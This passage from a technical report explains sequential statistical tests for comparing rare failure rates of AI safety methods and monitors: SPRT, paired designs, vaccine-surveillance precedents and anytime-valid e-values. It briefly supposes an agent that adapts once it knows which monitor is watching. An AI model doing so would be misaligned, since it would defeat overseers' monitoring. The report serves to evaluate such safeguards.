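A method's true failure rate will rarely equal either of the two named rates. The test's error guarantees still hold outside the interval between them, because a method with a 0.1% failure rate is even less likely to be rejected than one at 0.2%, and a 4% method is even less likely to pass than one at 1%. The guarantees don't apply inside the interval, where the best of the five methods falls at 0.5%. At that rate, a failure occurs about once every 200 rollouts, which is just often enough to offset the effect of the clean rollouts on the ratio. The ratio therefore has almost no tendency to move either way and reaches a threshold only by chance.

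| True failure rate | Chance of acceptance | Average rollouts | Still undecided after 913 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 97% | 573 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 54% | 797 | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 397 | 8% |

The sequential test would accept a method with a 0.5% rate about half the time, and the fixed-size test would accept it 52% of the time. To pass such a method reliably, the tester has to set 0.5% as the acceptable rate, which makes the test longer.

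Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that when the true rate lies between the two being tested, the SPRT can need more observations on average than a fixed-size test. In this example it doesn't, since its worst average is about 800 observations, against 913 for the fixed-size test. Whether it does depends on how small the error risks are. When both risks are equal and the two rates are close together, the SPRT's average at the worst point is proportional to [ln((1 − β)/α)]², and the fixed sample size is proportional, with the same constant, to (z_α + z_β)². At 5% risks these come to 8.7 and 10.8, so the SPRT is still shorter. At 1% they are nearly equal. At 0.1% they are 47.7 and 38.2, so the SPRT needs 25% more observations on average than the fixed-size test.

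### Long runs and caps

Some tests also run much longer than the average. If the true rate is 0.5%, about one test in twenty lasts more than 2,000 rollouts. The MIT notes prove that the test eventually ends and that the probability that it is still running falls at least geometrically. In this case, that probability falls by about 28% with every further 200 rollouts. This guarantee is of little use to an outside tester who has only a few days with a model.

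Most evaluators will therefore set a cap on the number of trials, which statisticians call truncation. The obvious choice here is 913, the size of the fixed test. If λ hasn't reached a threshold by then, the evaluator accepts the method when λ is below 1 (four or fewer failures) and rejects it otherwise. These forced decisions are less reliable than the ones made at the thresholds, so the risk of rejecting a method with a 0.2% failure rate rises from 2.9% to 4.5%, and the risk of accepting one with a 1% failure rate rises from 5.1% to 7.0%.

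TU Berlin's rule of thumb is that a cap has a negligible effect if it is at least twice the average length under the second hypothesis, which here is the unacceptable rate. In this example, twice the average is 794, so a cap of 913 satisfies the rule, but it still raises the rate of the more dangerous error well above its target. It is safer to calculate the risks for the particular cap.

The evaluator could instead count every undecided test as a rejection. The risk of accepting a 1% method then drops to 4.4%, but 16% of tests on a 0.2% method end in rejection. That may be acceptable when an unsafe method would do great damage and a rejected one can be tested again later with fresh rollouts. The evaluator could also report that the test was inconclusive, which adds to neither risk.

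### A test designed for the middle

In the 1950s and 1960s Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss looked for the test with the smallest average length at whichever true rate makes that average longest. Gary Lorden proposed the 2-SPRT as a solution in 1976. The evaluator picks a third rate between the other two, such as 0.5%, and runs two one-sided tests on the same results. One test can rule out 0.2% in favour of 0.5%, and the other can rule out 1% in favour of 0.5%. The evaluator stops as soon as either rate is ruled out, and judges the method unacceptable if that rate is 0.2% or acceptable if it is 1%. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the 2-SPRT with the right third rate solves Kiefer and Weiss's problem asymptotically, meaning that it approaches the best possible test as the error risks shrink.

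The acceptance and rejection boundaries of a 2-SPRT converge, so the test must eventually stop. With a threshold of 20 for each part, which keeps both risks at or below 5%, it runs for at most about 1,840 rollouts. However, it takes 595 rollouts to accept on a clean record, compared with 373 for an SPRT with the same guarantee. The 2-SPRT uses these extra rollouts in cases that an SPRT would settle quickly, so it suits an evaluator who expects the true rate to lie near the middle of the two rates being tested.

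Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, surveyed the available tools and found no packaged version of the 2-SPRT. Most open-source versions of the ordinary SPRT take a complete list of results and return a verdict, which is awkward for an evaluator deciding after each rollout whether to run another. Their own implementation takes one result at a time and can save its state, so an evaluation that lasts for days can resume after an interruption. It also makes the first decision final. When rollouts run in parallel, more results will arrive after the test has stopped, and letting them overturn the decision would change the test's error risks.

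## How can two rare failure rates be tested against each other?

A test against a threshold requires the evaluator to choose two rates in advance. When both methods' failure rates are unknown, there is no obvious pair to choose. Methods A and B could fail equally often at 0.5% of rollouts, 2%, or any other shared rate, and the evaluator can't compute a likelihood ratio without picking one.

Assuming a specific failure rate for A is risky. Suppose the evaluator expects A to fail 0.5% of the time, and tests "both fail at 0.5%" against "A fails at 0.5% and B at 2%". A's results are equally probable under both hypotheses, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio, leaving a threshold test of B alone. If the scenarios turn out to be harder than expected and both methods fail at 2%, the evaluator will wrongly conclude about 95% of the time that B is worse.

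Statisticians call the shared rate a nuisance parameter, meaning an unknown that affects the data but isn't what anyone wants to learn.

### Counting only the pairs that differ

Wald removed the shared rate in his 1947 book on sequential analysis, where he called the problem "double dichotomies" (two processes, each with two possible outcomes). The evaluator pairs one rollout of each method and discards every pair in which both fail or neither does. Meeker (1975) explains in *Sequential Tests for 2x2 Contingency Tables* that this reduces the comparison to a test of a single proportion.

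If the rollouts are independent, only A fails with probability pA(1 − pB), and only B fails with probability pB(1 − pA). Among the untied pairs, the share in which B is the one that failed is therefore

pB(1 − pA) / [pA(1 − pB) + pB(1 − pA)].

If pA = pB, the two terms in the denominator are the same and the share is exactly one half, whatever the common rate. When failures are rare, the factors 1 − pA and 1 − pB are close to 1, and the share is close to

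pB / (pA + pB).

For the standard pair, with A at 0.5% and B at 2%, this gives about 80% (80.2% exactly). The evaluator can now use the SPRT to decide whether a coin is fair or lands on B four times out of five.

The rates don't have to stay constant. If later scenarios are harder and both methods' rates rise from 1% to 5%, untied pairs become more common, but each one is still equally likely to favor either method. *Sequential Test with Three Possible Decisions* (Van Eeden, 1954) makes the same point about a related test, in which the two rates may change during the experiment as long as a given measure of the difference between them stays constant.

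The procedure discards data, and Wald conceded, according to Meeker, that it is not optimal in general because the difference in counts leaves out some of the information in the sample. The loss is tiny when failures are rare, as a blog post also titled *Sequential Analysis* points out. For the standard pair of methods, about 97.5% of trial pairs are free of failures, and these give almost no information about which method is worse. Both methods fail in only 1 trial pair in 10,000, so an evaluation of a thousand pairs will probably contain none. The loss is more serious at ordinary failure rates. If the methods failed 40% and 60% of the time, the evaluator would discard 24% of pairs because both failed.

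### Working the standard pair

The first hypothesis is that the methods fail equally often, and the second is that B fails four times as often as A. Each pair in which only B fails multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each pair in which only A fails multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With both error risks set at 5%, the thresholds are again 19 and 1/19.

The evaluator can work out the stopping points beforehand and keep them on a card:

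| Pairs where only A failed | Conclude that B is worse when B reaches | Conclude that the rates are equal if B has at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | – |
| 1 | 9 | – |
| 2 | 11 | – |
| 3 | 13 | – |
| 4 | 15 | 1 |
| 5 | 17 | 3 |
| 6 | 18 | 5 |

Five failures for one method and none for the other are not enough here, because they raise the ratio only to 1.6⁵ = 10.5. The same result crossed Pocock's boundary under the normal approximation.

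When B really fails four times as often, each untied pair adds an average of 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.193 to the log of the ratio. Wald's formula puts the average log ratio at the end of the test at 2.650, so the test needs about 2.650/0.193 = 14 untied pairs on average. About 2.48% of pairs are untied, so this takes about 550 rollouts per method.

That calculation ignores overshoot. Adding up the probabilities of every path to the stopping points gives about 16 untied pairs, or 630 rollouts per method. The two error risks are each about 3.7%, below their targets.

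A test with a fixed number of untied pairs needs at least 28 to reach 95% power at a 5% risk of a false positive. The evaluator concludes that B is worse if B was the method that failed in at least 19 of the 28. This result occurs 4.4% of the time when the methods are equal and 96% of the time when B fails four times as often. Collecting 28 untied pairs takes an average of 1,130 rollouts per method. The SPRT saves about 44% of these, or roughly $470,000 across both methods at $466 per rollout.

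| Test | Untied pairs | Rollouts per method, 0.5% against 2% | Rollouts per method, 0.05% against 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT, Wald's approximation | 14 | 550 | 5,500 |
| SPRT, exact calculation | 16 | 630 | 6,300 |
| Fixed number of untied pairs | 28 | 1,130 | 11,200 |

Stopping early reduces the number of trials needed by the same proportion at both sets of rates, but it doesn't change how that number grows as failures become rarer.

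The unknown shared rate still affects how long the test takes. If the methods are equal, the SPRT ends after about 14 untied pairs on average, which takes 350 rollouts of each method if both fail at 2%, but nearly 1,400 if both fail at 0.5%. Evaluators therefore need a cap. Meeker notes that some versions of the test cap the number of untied pairs and others cap the number of trials, but when failures are rare, only a cap on trials keeps the test within budget.

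### When the evaluator must pick one

Some evaluators have to deploy one of the two methods and want to avoid choosing the much worse one, but don't need to know whether the methods differ. Wald (1945) framed the problem this way in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, with the investigator choosing the risk of each wrong decision.

The hypotheses then become "B fails four times as often as A" and "A fails four times as often as B". Each untied pair changes the ratio by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, up or down. The Win-Vector blog post shows that in this symmetric case Wald's chart reduces to running until one option is more than k wins ahead. A lead of two gives a ratio of 16, just below the threshold of 19, and a lead of three gives 64. Stopping at a lead of three picks the wrong method 1 time in 65 and takes an average of about five untied pairs, or 200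 rollouts per method instead of 630.

This rule always names a winner, even when the methods are equal. In that case it stops after nine untied pairs on average and picks one method by chance. Van Eeden, in *A Sequential Test with Three Possible Decisions for Comparing Two Unknown Probabilities*, calls this a drawback of such two-decision tests and adds a third possible decision, that the rates are about the same. An evaluator who will publish "B is worse than A" needs that third option, but one who only has to choose a monitor by a deadline may not.

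The third verdict also suits an evaluator who doesn't know beforehand which method is likely to be worse. A simple way to get it is to run the equal-against-fourfold test in both directions and give each direction half of the false-positive risk. This raises the upper threshold from 19 to 38, so if all the failures come from one method, it takes eight of them to reach the threshold instead of seven.

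### Unequal numbers of rollouts

The one-half in the test comes from giving both methods the same number of rollouts. If B gets r rollouts for each rollout of A, and failures are rare, the share of failures that come from B is

r × pB / (pA + r × pB).

When the two methods have equal failure rates, B's expected share of the failures is r/(1 + r). If A gets two rollouts for every one of B, B should produce one third of the failures when the rates are equal, and would produce two thirds in the standard pair. If the rates were equal, an evaluator who forgot the adjustment and tested against one half would wrongly conclude that A was worse, because A had run more often.

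With this allocation, each failure of B doubles the likelihood ratio and each failure of A halves it, so the test stops when one method has five more failures than the other. This takes about 14 failures on average, from 940 rollouts of A and 470 of B. The total of 1,410 is 12% more than the 1,260 needed under equal allocation, which matters little if A's rollouts are much cheaper. *A Sequential Test for Two Binomial Populations* (Robbins, 1974) gives a procedure for two series observed at different rates, whether by design or not. Its error probability depends approximately on the odds ratio alone, pB(1 − pA)/[pA(1 − pB)], which for rare failures is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates.

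Allocation can also become unequal without the evaluator noticing. If A's rollouts take eight hours and B's take ten, more of A's verdicts will have arrived at any moment, so counting failures as they come in will make A look worse than it is. The evaluator can avoid this by numbering the rollouts beforehand and counting a pair only when both of its verdicts are in.

The same test also works for batches. Van Eeden describes a version for groups of trials that converts each method's observed rate with an arcsine formula, so that the difference is approximately normal for large groups. But in the first batch mentioned earlier, where one method had no failures and the other had five in 280 rollouts each, that formula gives a one-sided probability of 0.08% instead of the correct 3.1%, so pairing the rollouts within each batch is safer.

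### The precedent in vaccine safety

Public-health agencies face a very similar problem after they approve a vaccine. Serious adverse reactions are rare, data arrive every week, and officials want to know as soon as possible whether the vaccine is causing harm. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sponsors the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors new vaccines with the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), a method by Martin Kulldorff and colleagues. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes an early application to a meningococcal vaccine for adolescents, in which the project combined data from eight health plans and analysed them weekly.

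MaxSPRT removes the need to name a ratio in advance. The SPRT for the standard pair assumes that any difference is fourfold. If B really fails only twice as often as A, an untied pair adds just 0.008 to the log of the ratio on average, so the test mostly drifts. MaxSPRT instead compares equality with whichever ratio fits the results best. If x of n failures came from B under equal allocation, and x is more than half of n, the statistic is

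(2x/n)ˣ × [2(n − x)/n]ⁿ⁻ˣ.

Five failures to none give 2⁵ = 32, and eight to one give 22.

MaxSPRT fits the alternative hypothesis to the data, so Wald's thresholds no longer control the error rate. With a threshold of 19, a split of five failures to none would trigger an alarm, and this split has a 3.1% probability when the methods are equal. By the nineteenth failure, the total risk of a false alarm has reached 5%, and it continues to rise. MaxSPRT therefore requires a maximum sample size, and the analyst calculates the threshold that keeps the total risk at 5% up to that maximum.

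The method has two main versions. The Poisson version compares the number of adverse events with that expected from a known background rate. The binomial version compares vaccinated people, or the period just after vaccination, with a matched control. In a doctoral thesis reviewing 31 surveillance systems, Leite (2018) found that the Poisson version was the most common, at 44%, with the binomial version at 24%.

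The binomial version is better suited to comparing safety methods. The Poisson version would mean testing a new monitor against last year's failure rate for the old one. That base rate could again be wrong if the scenarios or the monitored model have changed since. Vaccine researchers often have no better option, because they can't decide who gets vaccinated. Leite found that only 75% of the studies dealt with confounding (differences between the groups other than the vaccine), mostly by adjusting the expected rate. A safety evaluator can assign scenarios to methods at random or run both methods on the same scenarios.

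The standard MaxSPRT used in vaccine surveillance has no lower threshold, so if a vaccine is harmless, monitoring continues to the planned maximum. This adds little expense when hospitals collect the data anyway, but an evaluator who pays for every rollout will usually want the option to stop when the methods look equal.

### Running both methods on the same scenarios

So far each rollout has drawn its own scenario. The evaluator could instead draw one scenario per pair and run both methods on it. Meeker warns that the two outcomes are then correlated, so the model of two independent samples is no longer correct. He adds that pairing can make a test more powerful.

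The test on untied pairs works however strongly A's and B's outcomes within a pair are correlated. A's failure rate is the probability that only A fails plus the probability that both fail, and B's is the probability that only B fails plus the probability that both fail. Both rates include the probability that both fail, so they are equal exactly when the two kinds of untied pair are equally likely. McNemar's test applies the same idea to a fixed-size sample.

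Suppose that a few scenarios are difficult for every method, and B fails in every scenario where A fails. For the standard pair, both methods then fail in 0.5% of pairs and only B fails in 1.5%. A never fails alone, so every untied pair counts against B, and the SPRT ends after seven untied pairs. That takes an average of 467 rollouts per method, about a quarter fewer than the 630 needed when failures are independent. If failures come from randomness in the model's behaviour and not from the scenario, pairing doesn't change the number of rollouts needed.

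The gain is modest because B's extra failures are rare, and pairing can't make them more frequent. Pairing can remove the misleading results in which only A fails, which make up about 0.5% of pairs when rollouts are independent.

### Scoring several monitors on stored rollouts

Monitors allow a much larger saving. A monitor that only reads an agent's actions and records alarms has no effect on what the agent does, so the evaluator can generate a rollout once, store it, and run every monitor on it. Anthropic ran this kind of analysis when it checked which classifiers would have blocked its three security incidents. Each stored rollout also needs only one verdict on whether the agent did harm, which matters when people have to confirm the verdicts.

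Running every monitor on the same rollouts halves the number of rollouts needed for two monitors and cuts it by 80% for five. It also pairs the results, so the test on untied pairs applies directly. If 630 rollouts at $466 each are enough to distinguish the standard pair, sharing them instead of running a separate set for each monitor reduces the cost from about $587,000 to $294,000, plus the cost of running the monitors.

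Stored rollouts in which the agent did harm are especially useful. The two monitors described earlier, which miss 10% and 40% of harmful rollouts, would disagree on 42% of them if their misses were independent. The same SPRT would then tell the monitors apart after scoring both on the same set of harmful rollouts, fewer than 30 on average. A developer could also score a new monitor on this archive before generating any new rollouts.

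An evaluator can reuse stored rollouts only if the monitor leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged or its alarm ends the task. If the alarm ends the task, the evaluator only needs to check whether it came before the harm. But if a monitor blocks an action at step 12 and lets the agent continue, the stored record shows only what the agent did when nothing blocked it, whereas a blocked agent might give up or try another route to the same goal. Each monitor then needs its own rollouts, as it does if the agent knows which monitor is watching and adapts. Training interventions also need their own rollouts, since they change the model that produces the behaviour.

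Early stopping also saves less when rollouts are already stored. If a thousand rollouts exist, the evaluator may as well use all of them, since stopping at the 600th would save only the work of scoring the other 400. The sequential test becomes worthwhile again when the archive runs out and new rollouts have to be generated.

### Stopping regions found by computer

Wald dealt with the unknown base rate by discarding tied pairs. Snyder and colleagues, the robotics researchers who warned against extending an inconclusive test, instead keep both success counts and use a computer to search for the best places to stop. Their method is called STEP (Sequential Testing for Efficient Policy Comparison).

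After n trials of each robot policy, there are (n + 1)² possible pairs of success counts. For each of about 100 shared success rates between 0 and 1, the program calculates the probability of reaching each pair without having stopped earlier. It then marks as many pairs as possible as stopping points while keeping the false-positive risk within a limit at all of those rates. The limit rises evenly with the number of trials, so the test allows half of the total risk by half the maximum number of trials. This is alpha spending with exact probabilities instead of the normal curve. The program finishes before the first trial, so the evaluator only has to look up the current counts.

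Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with two earlier sequential tests. One, due to Tze Leung Lai, also has a maximum number of trials but relies on the normal approximation. The other is an anytime-valid test, which has no maximum. In three simulated tasks, each with a false-positive risk of 1% and a maximum of 500 trials per policy, the tests separated two robot policies after these numbers of trials:

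| Task | Success rates | STEP | Anytime-valid test | Lai's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 36 | 33 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 131 | 192 | 125 |
| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 225 | 329 | 417 |
| Total | | 392 | 554 | 578 |

The paper claims a saving of up to 32%, and the totals show a reduction of that size against Lai's test, but these figures come from one sequence of results per task. When Snyder and colleagues generated 400 new sequences with the same success rates, STEP needed an average of 499 trials in total, compared with 606 for the anytime-valid test and 672 for Lai's, which are average savings of 18% and 26%.

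Setting a generous maximum number of trials adds few trials in practice. In a towel-folding experiment on a real robot, where the two policies had success rates of 56% and 92%, STEP stopped after 19 trials per policy when the maximum was 50 and after 23 when it was 500.

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary success rates. The main simulations used 45 pairs of rates between 5% and 95%, and the rarest pair was 5% against 15%. The cube-stacking task is the exception and the closest to a comparison of safety methods, because the mathematics is the same whether the rare event is a success or a failure. STEP beat both competing methods on this task and was probably close to the limit of what any test can do without knowing the rates. A policy with a 3% success rate produces about seven successes in 225 trials on average. If the two policies were equally good, the chance that all seven successes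 came from that policy would be 1 in 128, just within the 1% risk.

The standard pair would need a maximum above 500 rollouts per method, because 500 rollouts of each produce only about 12 failures in total. Raising the maximum to 1,500 would increase the number of possible count pairs at the last step from about 250,000 to 2.25 million. Nearly all of these pairs involve hundreds of failures, which methods that rarely fail will never reach, so a program designed for this purpose could probably ignore them. Snyder and colleagues report no single-task comparison with a maximum that large.

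A follow-up, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), extends sequential comparison to outcomes other than success or failure. For safety methods, the outcome might be a score for how far an agent got towards causing harm, so rollouts without a failure would also help distinguish the methods. The evaluator would first have to show that the method with the better score also fails less often.

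## How can a result stay valid whenever the evaluator looks?

Group-sequential designs and STEP require the evaluator to fix a maximum number of rollouts in advance, and the SPRT requires two rates or a ratio. Anytime-valid inference needs no maximum. Its error guarantee holds whether the evaluator stops after ten rollouts or ten thousand, or pauses for a month and then continues.

### A bet against the null hypothesis

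Anytime-valid methods treat a test as a betting game. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a bettor who buys a test statistic at its expected value under the null hypothesis and then receives its actual value. If the null hypothesis is true, the price is fair and no strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence against the null hypothesis.

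Take the untied pairs, in which exactly one of methods A and B fails. If the methods fail equally often, each untied pair is a fair coin toss, so the bettor gets even odds. Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and always stakes 60% of current wealth on B being the one that failed. When B fails, wealth grows by a factor of 1.6, and when A fails, it shrinks by a factor of 0.4. Under the null hypothesis the average factor is

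0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.

These are the factors of the SPRT for a fourfold difference, so its likelihood ratio can be read as a bettor's wealth. If B fails seven times and A never does, the bettor has $26.84.

The bettor can choose a new stake for each pair based on all earlier results, as long as they choose it before seeing that pair's outcome.

### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than its current value. The bettor's wealth is one whenever the null hypothesis is true. In his 1939 thesis, Jean Ville proved that if such a process starts at 1 and can't go below zero, then

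P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To prove this, suppose the bettor leaves the game when wealth first reaches $20, or after N pairs if it hasn't by then. No bet has a positive expected profit, so the expected wealth on leaving is at most $1. If the bettor reaches $20 with probability q, the expected wealth is at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20. This holds for every N, so it also holds for a game without a time limit.

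An evaluator who declares a difference when wealth reaches $20 therefore has a false-positive risk of at most 5%, however often they look. When the two methods are equal, wealth usually shrinks, whereas the z statistic of a fixed-size test eventually crosses any constant threshold. With a 60% stake, one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, a loss of about 20% per bet. Average wealth stays at $1 only because rare lucky streaks offset these losses.

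An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running e-value that keeps this property at any stopping time. The reciprocal of the e-process's highest value so far is a p-value that is also valid at any stopping time.

This lets the evaluator do several things that a group-sequential design doesn't allow. If wealth is at 15 when the planned rollouts run out, the evaluator can run more. The evaluator can also combine two separate evaluations of the same methods by multiplying their e-values, so results of 5 and 4.5 give 22.5. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, point out that this remains valid even if the first result prompted the second evaluation, whereas Fisher's standard method of combining p-values does not. When rollouts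 finish in large batches, the evaluator can process each batch in an order fixed beforehand and count a crossing that occurs partway through.

If two methods are equal, Ville's inequality limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 to 5%. It doesn't imply that, once wealth has reached 20, the chance that the methods are equal is only 5%. Snyder and colleagues state their main theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* as the second claim, but their proof establishes the first.

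An e-value also cannot reach a threshold of 20 when very few pairs differ. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao compared several ways of getting answers from a language model under a time limit and found visible differences in average performance, but the largest e-value was only 3.675. It came from a comparison in which the two policies differed on three of 120 prompts. Even a bettor who staked everything on the right side all three times would have reached only 2³ = 8.

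### From a test to a confidence sequence

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each rollout, that all contain the true value simultaneously with a stated probability. Darling and Robbins published confidence sequences for the mean, variance and median in 1967, and in 1970 Robbins used mixtures of bets to construct them. Turner and colleagues write that interest grew sharply only in recent years, partly because of the replication crisis in science. In one survey they cite, more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good.

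Howard, Ramdas, McAuliffe and Sekhon extended the theory in 2021 to data whose distribution is unknown, without large-sample approximations. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) builds narrower confidence sequences from explicit bets. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field, whose applications include election audits and detecting sudden changes in a data stream.

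The construction runs many tests at once. For every candidate failure rate m between 0 and 1, a separate bettor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the true rate is m. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write the confidence sequence as

C = {m : W(m) < 1/α},

where W(m) is the wealth of the bettor against m. The evaluator drops a candidate when its bettor reaches 20. The true rate drops out only if the bettor against it reaches 20, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%. The bettors against false values can do as well as they like.

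After k failures in n rollouts, one way to compute the wealth is

W(m) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ w(p) dp / [mᵏ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

The weight w(p) is the share of the initial dollar placed on a true rate of p. An evaluator who expects rates of around 2% might choose w(p) = 49(1 − p)⁴⁸, which has a mean of 2%. If 20 of the first 1,000 rollouts end in failure, the interval runs from 0.9% to 3.6%, compared with 1.2% to 3.1% for an exact interval for a single look at the same data.

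### Why the bets have to adapt to rare failures

Hoeffding's inequality gives a much simpler interval, which requires only that each outcome lies between 0 and 1. Its half-width for a single look is

√[ln(2/α) / 2n],

which at 1,000 rollouts is 4.3 percentage points. With 20 failures it would put the failure rate between 0% and 6.3%, so the evaluator couldn't tell the 2% method from the 0.5% or the 4% method. The corresponding anytime-valid interval is wider still, at least ±4.8 points.

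Hoeffding's inequality is weak here because it allows for the largest possible variance. A pass-or-fail outcome with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0196 when p is 2%. Hoeffding's interval is therefore about three and a half times as wide as a 2% rate requires, and this ratio grows as failures get rarer.

*Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) distinguishes two methods that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use to address this. One sets the interval's width using the variance estimated from earlier observations. The other bets directly for and against each candidate mean. In an example with measurements between 0 and 1, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the betting intervals adapt to both small variance and asymmetry, and are narrower than the alternatives. Asymmetry also matters for rare failures. The interval from 0.9% to 3.6% rightly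 extends further above the observed 2% than below it, because the true rate can't be negative.

### Betting on two unknown rates

Turner and colleagues found a bet on the full result of each pair, including the tied pairs that Wald discarded. If the methods fail equally often, the bet is fair or unfavourable, whatever their shared failure rate.

Let θA and θB be the rates that the bettor expects, and let θ₀ be their average. The e-value for one rollout of each method is

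[P(A's result at θA) / P(A's result at θ₀)] × [P(B's result at θB) / P(B's result at θ₀)].

For the standard pair, θA is 0.5%, θB is 2% and θ₀ is 1.25%. If only B fails, the first factor is 0.995/0.9875 and the second is 0.02/0.0125, which multiply to 1.61. The four possible results are:

| Result of the pair | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Only B fails | 1.61 |
| Only A fails | 0.40 |
| Both fail | 0.64 |
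| Neither fails | 0.99994 |

A thousand clean pairs in a row reduce wealth by only about 6%.

The bet is never favourable under the null hypothesis, in which both methods fail at the same rate p. Each factor's expected value depends on p, but the two expected values always add up to 2. If one is 1.005, the other is 0.995. Because the two rollouts are independent, the expected value of the e-value is the product of the two expected values, and two positive numbers that add up to 2 have a product of at most 1. This holds for every p, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate p to keep the error guarantee.

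Turner and colleagues prove that no other e-value gives a higher expected growth in log wealth if the rates are as the bettor expects. They also report that Wald's version does substantially worse when the difference between the rates is large. The two perform almost equally when failures are rare. At the standard pair's rates, the average log growth per pair is 0.00488 with their e-value and 0.00486 with Wald's, a difference of about a quarter of one percent. Their e-value can also be used to test for a minimum difference in percentage points, whereas Wald's depends only on the odds ratio.

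It also works with unequal numbers of rollouts. The evaluator groups the results into blocks, say two rollouts of A and one of B, and θ₀ becomes the average weighted by those numbers. For the standard pair, each failure changes wealth by the same factor of two as in the SPRT with that allocation. The block sizes can change as results come in, but the decision to end a block can't depend on the outcomes inside it. The evaluator can stop only between blocks and leaves out any unfinished block.

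### How much to stake

A bettor who stakes everything reaches a wealth of 20 fastest but can lose it all on one result. The rule of three can be read as this kind of bet. To test whether a method's failure rate is at least 1%, the bettor stakes everything on each rollout being clean. Each clean rollout multiplies wealth by 1/0.99, so wealth passes 20 after 299 clean rollouts, but a single failure leaves nothing to bet. The SPRT of 0.2% against 1% is a more cautious bet. It needs 373 clean rollouts to reach 20, but a failure only divides wealth by five.

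The usual compromise is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, a rule that John Kelly proposed for gambling in 1956. Turner and colleagues cite a 1961 result by Breiman that this rule also minimises the expected number of observations needed to reach the threshold. If q is the probability that B is the method that failed in an untied pair, the best stake is 2q − 1. For the standard pair, q is 80%, so the best stake is 60%.

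The evaluator doesn't know q, and a bad guess can make the test much longer. If the two rates are actually 0.5% and 1%, the best stake is about a third. A bettor who keeps staking 60% gains so little from each untied pair that reaching 20 takes more than 20,000 rollouts per method on average. The false-positive risk is still at most 5%, but the test takes too long to be useful.

One remedy is Robbins's mixture. The bettor splits the initial dollar among many smaller bettors with different stakes, who play separately. Their combined wealth is an average of fair games and so is itself fair. Applied to a likelihood ratio, this gives the mixture SPRT. If the dollar is spread evenly over all stakes from 0% to 100%, the wealth after x failures of B alone and y of A alone is

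∫₀¹ (1 + s)ˣ(1 − s)ʸ ds,

where s is the stake. The next table compares it with a fixed stake of 60%:

| Pairs where only A failed | Failures of B needed, stake fixed at 60% | Failures of B needed, mixture of stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 13 | 14 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 |

The mixture doesn't require the evaluator to guess the ratio, and in each row it needs at most one more failure of B than the test that does. When the rates are 0.5% and 1%, the mixture typically reaches 20 after about 5,100 rollouts per method.

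MaxSPRT, the vaccine-safety method, instead uses the wealth of whichever small bettor did best in hindsight. Nobody could have known beforehand which bettor that would be, so the game isn't fair and Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

### Learning the stake from the results

Alternatively, the bettor can update the stake as failures come in. For each new block, Turner and colleagues set θA and θB to the methods' failure rates estimated from all earlier blocks, after adding 0.18 imaginary failures and 0.18 imaginary passes per method. They chose 0.18 by simulation to minimize the bettor's worst-case shortfall relative to a bettor who knew the true rates.

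Such a bettor starts slowly when failures are rare. Before the first failure the two estimates are the same, so there is nothing to bet on and wealth stays at $1. If only B fails, its second failure multiplies wealth by about 1.74 and its third by about 1.85. After six failures of B and none of A, wealth is about $22.

These counts come from SWEPIS, a Swedish trial that compared inducing labour at 41 weeks of pregnancy with waiting until 42 weeks. Investigators stopped the trial early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the 42-week group and none among 1,381 in the 41-week group. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.015, but that value is valid only if the group sizes were fixed in advance.

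Turner and colleagues asked whether continuous monitoring with e-values would also have stopped the trial. They didn't have the order of the events, so they simulated 1,000 possible orders. One of their bettors, which used a baseline rate of 0.01% and a minimum difference of 0.318 percentage points from an earlier meta-analysis, would have stopped the trial before the sixth stillbirth in every simulated order. With those rates, each stillbirth multiplies the bettor's wealth by about 1.94, so five multiply it by about 27.

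The example is encouraging because the counts are as small as those in a safety evaluation. But the researchers chose the bets after they knew the trial's result. Wagenmakers and Ly had earlier analyzed the same data and found much weaker evidence, with Bayes factors between 1 and 5.4 depending on the prior assumptions. With six events, the choice of bet can determine whether the result reaches the threshold, so the evaluator should publish the bet before the first rollout.

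### N-SCORE and graded outcomes

N-SCORE, the test that Snyder and colleagues developed in *Beyond Binary Success*, learns the stake in a similar way. It multiplies wealth after each pair of trials by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₀ and r₁ are the scores of the old and new robot policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the stake. Under the null hypothesis the new policy's average score is no higher than the old one's, so the expected factor is at most 1.

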